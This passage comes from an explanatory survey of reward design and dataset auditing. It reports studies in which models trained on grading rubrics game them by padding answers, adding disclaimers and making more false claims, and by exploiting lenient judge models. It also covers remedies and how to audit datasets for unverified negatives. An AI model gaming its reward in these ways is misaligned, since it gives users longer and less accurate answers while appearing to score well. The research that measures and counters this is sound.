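| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
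| No other forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Satisfaction rose by 14.9 points for presence criteria and fell by 2.0 points for absence criteria. The largest gains were for disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

Three stronger models then compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

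Responses nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, even though the reward did not come from a preference-trained reward model, which is known to favor length. Among responses to the same prompts at different points in training, those that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to presence criteria, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

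Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. They did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance, and they ran each configuration only once. The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, which fits its larger share of absence criteria. But they used HealthBench only for testing, so this doesn't show what training on more balanced rubrics would do.

### When the judge makes the mistake

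A judge can also misapply a good rubric. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues had their three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge for medical prompts, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Fan and Yoon's *MetaRubric* (2026) tested judges more directly by deleting from responses everything that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had given credit before the deletion. Adding more absence criteria would not fix such a judge, since it could misapply those too.

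The original model was preferred on 78.4% of prompts in the run with the more accurate judge. Better judging roughly halved the drop in overall quality. The remaining drop could come from what the rubrics leave out.

### Rewarding precision

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested this by changing the reward. They point out that a typical rubric measures recall, the share of the desired content that a response covers. Their reward, FORK, adds precision, the share of the response that is both needed and true. It works as follows:

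1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence each.
2. It matches the units to the criteria they help to satisfy. Each criterion has one credit, which its matching units share equally, so four sentences that make the same point get a quarter each.
3. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the model sets for that response.
4. The model also checks whether each unit is factually correct.
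5. Precision is the number of units that are both necessary and correct, divided by the number of all units.

The reward combines the two measures:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

With β = 1, this is the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, while a larger β favors recall. Ryu and colleagues trained the same small model as Mahmoud and colleagues on RubricHub's medical prompts. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

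| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general absence criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference of a judge | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
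| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK raised the win rate to 68.0%, compared with 10.6% for the best reward that measured only coverage and 3.1% for the standard one. Its recall was about three points lower than the standard rubric's. A version with β = 1.25 avoided that loss and satisfied 42.9% of the absence criteria, compared with 40.4% before training and 37.2% after standard training.

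The comparison strengthens the causal case because only the reward changed, while the starting model, prompts and training judge stayed the same. Penalizing unnecessary and false content prevented most of the damage. But giving absence criteria more weight hardly helped, so the result doesn't show that a shortage of those criteria caused the damage. Extra weight only affects faults that a criterion already mentions.

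The two general criteria, which required every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct, did mention the main faults, but they hardly helped either. This is probably because each gets a single yes-or-no verdict. A response loses the points for its first unnecessary sentence, and 20 more don't lower its score further. Under FORK, every unnecessary sentence lowers precision. Rewarding a judge's overall preference worked almost as well without any list of faults, but the responses covered less of the desired content.

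The final comparison partly favors FORK, because GPT-5.4 judged by correctness, relevance and conciseness, which are close to what FORK rewards. With differently worded instructions for the judge, FORK still won 84.8% of comparisons.

### The two answers under the new reward

Suppose 90% of the sentences in the careful answer are necessary and correct, compared with 50% in the padded answer. The careful answer has a recall of 6/9 ≈ 0.67.

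| | Recall | Precision | F1 | With β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Padded answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The careful answer scores higher on F1, and the padded one would need a precision above about 0.62 to overtake it. With β = 2, recall counts so much that the padded answer again scores higher. Ryu and colleagues also got worse precision with β = 2 than with β = 1.25, and no better recall.

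FORK still depends on complete presence criteria. In the carbon dioxide example, one response adds that the limewater reaction is specific to that gas. Rezaei and colleagues consider this useful, but no criterion covers it, so FORK would count the sentence as unnecessary. When a presence criterion is missing, an ordinary rubric gives the useful content no credit, but FORK penalizes it.

### Adding up the points differently

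*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that the problem lies mainly in adding up separate criteria. A model can miss the one decision that matters, such as sending a patient to the emergency room, and make up the lost points with easy advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics and varied how they converted the verdicts on each criterion into a reward. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training.

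| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The all-or-nothing groups and the overall score use the same criteria as the plain sum, so how the criteria are combined matters. But it doesn't explain everything, because every trained version in the table still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness.

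A failure clause is an absence criterion that cancels all the credit for its group if, for example, the response delays urgent care. The researchers added a needless high-risk test to the untrained model's answers. The standard reward hardly changed (+0.3 points), because no criterion forbade the test. With failure clauses, the reward fell by 5.8 points. In training, though, removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points.

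In the example with ten criteria, suppose the absence criterion shares a group with three presence criteria, and the other six form two groups of three. The padded answer loses the whole first group and scores 0.6. The careful answer keeps its 0.7 if its six presence criteria fill the first group and one other. If it instead meets two presence criteria in each group, it scores zero, so the criteria in a group need to belong together. *V-Rubrics* (2026) lets a single confirmed pitfall cancel all credit for a response, so one false alarm by the judge can erase a good response's entire score.

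### Revising the rubric during training

A team can also wait until the model makes mistakes and then write criteria against them. Rezaei and colleagues compare responses from the current model with those from an earlier version. For each prompt, a language model examines eight such pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into about eight new criteria. One such criterion is "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

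On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, this raised the win rate to 55.0%, compared with 46.4% for fixed human-written rubrics and 44.4% for those rubrics plus a fixed list of general requirements. After a correction for length, the rates were 30.4%, 28.0% and 30.3%, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. The same method reached a win rate of 10.6% in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, where responses averaged 8,736 characters. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but neither suggests that adding criteria during training reliably prevents padding.

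Other methods use explicit penalties. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write research reports with sources. At each step, a language model wrote criteria for new strengths and new faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to get a better citation score. Software then kept the criteria on which the current responses differed most and dropped any on which they all scored the same, since those can't help rank them. A fault that appears in every response therefore goes unpenalized, just as an attribute shared by both responses cancels out of a preference comparison.

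Discarding criteria also loses the record of past mistakes. *AMARIS* (2026) addresses this by storing a diagnosis from each round of training, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). When a penalty no longer separates responses, *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes how to rewrite it to also catch subtler forms of the same fault. Fan and Yoon mainly clarify wording, for example by replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location", and accept a change only if it brings verdicts closer to reference judgments. This helps more with errors in judging than with missing criteria.

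*Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids the work of writing penalties by scoring against a random selection of the existing criteria each time. That may make a rubric harder to exploit, but it can't penalize a fault that the rubric never mentions.

Revision works best for faults that are easy to see, such as copied text or self-praise. A reviewing model that has learned a false medical claim won't write a criterion against it. Open Images had a similar limit because its annotators checked only the labels a classifier had proposed. A team can reduce this gap by having experts read a random sample of responses without the rubric and write down every fault they find.

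## Documenting and auditing a dataset for missing negatives

Most people who train a model on a dataset had no part in making it and can't ask the annotators what they looked for. They have only the labels and whatever the creators wrote about them. To judge whether a blank label for "surfboard" means that there was no surfboard, they need to know:

- The exact instructions. Workers who have to describe the important parts of a scene won't mention a missing surfboard, and may skip a small one that is there.
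- The interface. Visual Genome's software blocked common phrases, so some of its blanks are things that an annotator saw and tried to enter.
- What annotators saw with each example, such as taboo words or a model's suggestions.
- The pay, and what it rewarded.
- The answer format. An empty tick box is weaker evidence than a "no".
- Which concepts someone checked on which examples.

Only the last item answers the question directly, and the other five help a reader estimate how likely annotators were to record a surfboard if one was present.

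### Two sets of questions for dataset creators

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that creators answer more than fifty questions about every dataset, much as manufacturers publish a datasheet for each electronic component. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) contains questions about crowdsourced annotation. The table shows which items on the list these questions cover.

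| What the reader needs | Datasheets for Datasets | CrowdWorkSheets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions | No | Yes |
| Interface | Partly | Partly |
| What annotators saw with each example | No | No |
| Pay | Yes | Yes |
| Answer format | No | Only if the instructions include it |
| Concepts checked on each example | No | No |

Gebru and colleagues ask whether any information is missing from individual examples, and why. This could expose the missing negatives, but only if the creators think of a blank as missing information. A team labeling surfboards that takes every blank to mean "no surfboard" would answer that nothing is missing. Gebru and colleagues also ask how the creators processed missing values, which could reveal that they turned blanks into negatives. They request the exact wording of any notice or consent form for people whose data is in the dataset, but not of the annotators'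 instructions.

Díaz and colleagues do request those instructions. For COCO's captions, they would be enough to warn a reader that a blank is weak evidence of absence. For LVIS, where annotators checked different categories in different pictures, the instructions would not show which pictures had been checked for surfboards. In the worked example in *CrowdWorkSheets*, annotators rate each of 20,000 tweets for toxicity on a four-point scale, so there are no blanks to interpret.

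Dataset documentation would supply most of the missing information if it also stated, for each concept, which examples someone checked for it and how the dataset marks those where they found nothing. LVIS and Open Images publish this information as data, which is more useful than a description because software can count it.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes a third format, the Dataset Nutrition Label, which reports statistics such as the joint distribution of variables. This distribution is close to the four-cell table for surfboards and sea. But if the dataset's creators stored blanks as zeros, it will include many absences that nobody verified.

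### How often papers describe their labeling

Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, read a random sample of 200 papers from 2013 to 2018 that mentioned machine learning. In 45 of those papers, the researchers had apparently collected new human labels. The table shows how many of the 45 gave no information on each point.

| Point | Papers with no information |
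|---|---|
| Who did the labeling | 42% |
| Instructions | 49% |
| Pay | 69% |
| Whether several people labeled the same item | 69% |
| Training of the labelers | 84% |

An earlier study by the same lead researcher, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), covered papers that used Twitter data. None of those papers reported how much crowdworkers earned.

These figures are themselves counts of verified negatives. At least four people read each paper, and they all gave the same answer to the question about instructions for only 47.5% of the papers. Most disagreements arose because some readers overlooked a passage that others found, so a single reader would probably have reported too many absences.

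Reporting has since improved in some respects. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) compares language processing research from 2018–2021 with research from 2022–2025 to see whether a reporting checklist had an effect. The share that stated the total number of annotators rose from 49.5% to 68.4%, but the share that stated how many people labeled each item fell from 68.9% to 63.2%. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of either change the checklist caused. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that dataset creators on public repositories describe a dataset's uses most fully and its collection and processing least. Readers need those collection and processing details to interpret a blank.

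Reusing a dataset can also leave gaps in its documentation. NeurIPS, a major AI conference, asks researchers who use crowdsourcing whether their paper includes the full instructions, screenshots and pay. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) answers "N/A" because it analyzes two preference datasets that other people had collected. That follows the rules, but it means that nobody who reuses a dataset has to supply what its original creators left out. In the sample by Geiger and colleagues, more than half of the papers with human labels relied entirely on existing ones.

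### What pictures add to instructions

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, looked at competitions registered over two years with MICCAI, the largest international society in that field. In its guideline, MICCAI explicitly asks organizers for their labeling instructions, but 76% of the competitions reported none.

They also tested how instructions affect annotation errors by having 864 people mark medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images, using one of three versions: a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures. They counted an annotation as a severe error if it had no overlap with the correct one. The longer text alone made no significant difference. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with the short text, and the improvement was mainly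 on difficult images.

A dataset's documentation should therefore include the example pictures along with the text. The result also suggests that describing a counterexample in words may not be enough, though Rädsch and colleagues measured how well people marked instruments, not whether they recorded absences. Neither they nor Geiger and colleagues tested whether better documentation leads to models with fewer entangled concepts.

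### What companies disclose about preference data

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) used ten questions to review the public documents for six families of language models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The documents mostly described the form of the human feedback, such as comparisons between responses. They gave limited detail on how the companies selected and trained annotators, chose prompts and filtered the data. Prompts and filters help determine which combinations of attributes can appear in a dataset. For example, a company that discards very long responses may delete the long inaccurate answers that annotators ranked below short accurate ones.

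Published instructions may not be the whole annotation protocol. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers, who wrote that they answered questions about edge cases from annotators for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, in a shared chat room. An outsider would need those answers as well as the instructions. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that outsiders don't know exactly how this translates into data collection.

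Community Alignment shows that fuller disclosure is possible. Zhang and colleagues published the exact instructions, which told annotators to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric. They also reported the distribution of work across annotators and the hourly pay, which ranged from $28 to $90 depending on country and education.

### Describing preference data automatically

Software can find some gaps that documents don't mention. The method by Movva and colleagues works as follows:

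1. A model converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software subtracts one response's list from the other's.
2. A small network learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair.
3. GPT-5 reads a few pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model checks the description on up to 300 other pairs.
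4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The first three steps need no preference labels, so a team can see how its responses differ before it pays anyone to compare them. For example, responses in PRISM differed largely in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content.

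The fourth step revealed what looks like a pair of entangled concepts. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. When the researchers read the examples, sustainability mostly seemed irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could learn to penalize the topic even when a user asks about it. To prevent this, the data would need pairs in which sustainability is relevant and the response that discusses it wins.

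Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their method as with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which summarizes preference data as written principles. But they left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because the lists of numbers are unlikely to capture correctness. A team therefore can't use their method to find out whether accuracy and length are entangled. That requires checking facts, and a language model can do some of this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used one to grade the users' claims in 41,787 examples from three preference datasets. Two of these, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, differed substantially in how valid the claims were. This matters because a correction can beat flattery only in examples where the user's claim is wrong.

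### Records about the annotators

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for a different hidden variable, the annotator's state of mind. They suggest that people who work under prolonged strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. This is a hypothesis, and they present no results, but testing it would take records that few datasets include:

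| Record | Usually available? |
|---|---|
| Prompts, responses and choices | Yes |
| Time of each choice | Often |
| Annotator ID | Not reliably |
| Earlier content seen, time on task, breaks and workload | No |
| Which tasks went to which annotator | Often missing |

Without shift records, annotators' strain can become entangled with the topic of the prompt. If annotators see distressing prompts only at the end of long shifts, nobody can tell whether they chose the comforting response because of the prompt or because of the strain. To separate the two, an auditor would need some distressing prompts from early in a shift and some neutral ones from late in a shift. Timestamps and annotator IDs would at least let the auditor roughly reconstruct the shifts.

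Annotator IDs also make it possible to test how much majority labels depend on inconsistent annotators. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent from two preference datasets. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody can repeat that test on a dataset that stores only the majority label.

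### Auditing image labels

Gebru and colleagues caution that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, so someone still has to count. For two concepts, an audit could go like this:

1. Count the verified cases in each of the four cells, and count the blanks separately.
2. Flag any mismatched cell with less than about a third as many verified cases as the smaller matched cell.
3. Draw a random sample from each group of blanks and have people check it.
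4. Estimate how many examples each cell really contains, with an error margin.
5. Decide whether to label more of the existing examples or collect new ones.

Suppose the surfboard team now has 10,000 photographs. Annotators recorded whether each one shows the sea, but often left the surfboard label blank.

| | Board verified | No board verified | Board label blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1,400 | 100 | 2,500 |
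| No sea | 3 | 1,997 | 4,000 |

The threshold is 1,400/3 ≈ 467, so the team flags both mismatched cells (boards without sea and sea without boards). It then checks 400 random blanks from each row and finds boards in 40 of the pictures with sea (10%) and in 2 of those without sea (0.5%).

The usual error margin, ±1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give a negative lower limit for 2 out of 400. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a share p of n checked pictures, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

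(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 2 out of 400, this gives 0.14% to 1.8%, or between 5 and 72 of the 4,000 blanks. Adding the verified cases gives these totals:

| Cell | Verified before the audit | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and sea | 1,400 | 1,650 | 1,586–1,733 |
| Sea, no board | 100 | 2,350 | 2,267–2,414 |
| Board, no sea | 3 | 23 | 8–75 |
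| Neither | 1,997 | 5,977 | 5,925–5,992 |

The two flagged cells need different remedies. The folder already contains thousands of photographs of empty seas. The audit confirmed 360 of them, which brings the team's verified total to 460, and checking a few dozen more blanks would add to it. But the team has only 5 verified photographs of boards on dry land. Checking the other 3,600 blanks without sea would probably turn up about 18 more, and even the top of the interval would leave the team some 400 short, so it needs to take or find new photographs.

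The audit also shows that if the team counted all the blanks as negative, about 20 boards on dry land would be labeled "no surfboard", compared with 3 labeled correctly.

These estimates will look better than they are if checkers overlook boards or if the team samples whole albums. To measure how many boards checkers miss, the team can mix in pictures already known to contain them. If checkers find only 70% of those boards, the estimate of 20 becomes about 29. The team should also draw single pictures instead of whole albums, because pictures in an album resemble each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for such clusters, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With albums of 20 pictures and a correlation of 0.2, a sample of 400 gives only as much information as about 83 independent pictures.

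### Auditing preference pairs

The same steps work for accuracy and length. Software can measure length, but most preference data has no labels for which response was more accurate. Suppose a team has 10,000 comparisons, of which the longer response won 7,000 and the shorter one 3,000. Fact-checkers examine 400 random pairs from each group.

| Winner | Winner more accurate | Winner less accurate | Equally accurate |
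|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Shorter response | 40 | 60 | 300 |

Scaled up to the whole dataset, these are the pairs in which accuracy differs:

| Winner | Estimated pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and more accurate | 3,500 | 3,160–3,840 |
| Longer and less accurate | 350 | 230–530 |
| Shorter and more accurate | 300 | 220–400 |
| Shorter and less accurate | 450 | 360–560 |

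The more accurate response is shorter in about 650 of these 4,600 pairs, or 14%. Accuracy and length favor different responses only in these pairs, and the more accurate response won about 46% of them, compared with 89% of the pairs where it was longer. So the dataset has few informative pairs, and their labels don't consistently favor accuracy.

Having the original annotators compare more pairs of the same kind would repeat the second problem. The team could instead correct the 350 pairs in which a long, less accurate response won, but finding them among the 7,000 would mean fact-checking the 6,600 pairs not yet checked, which would take 550 hours at five minutes each. Writing about 1,050 new pairs in which a short, accurate response beats a long, inaccurate one may take less time. That would raise the share of informative pairs to 30%, and the more accurate response would win 79% of them.

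### Pairs that nobody thinks to check

Both audits began with a suspicion about two particular concepts. LVIS has 1,203 categories, which make 723,003 pairs. Software can count the verified cases for every pair, but people can check samples of blanks for only a few. A team could start with the pairs whose categories appear together most often, or with those where a model's accuracy drops when one category is missing.

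An audit of concept pairs can also miss a problem that involves a third concept. If the team adds 475 surfboards on dry land and all of them are on car roofs, the count of surfboards without sea will look fine. The problem appears only if someone also counts surfboards with neither sea nor cars.

Counting labels can't reveal a concept that has no label. If every picture of skis without a person shows them leaning against a wall, and "wall" isn't on the list of categories, the counts won't include it. Automated descriptions can suggest concepts that nobody listed, but the method by Movva and colleagues finds only features that differ between the two responses in a pair. If every response in a dataset sounds confident, the method will miss confidence, and someone has to read the responses to notice that none of them expresses doubt.
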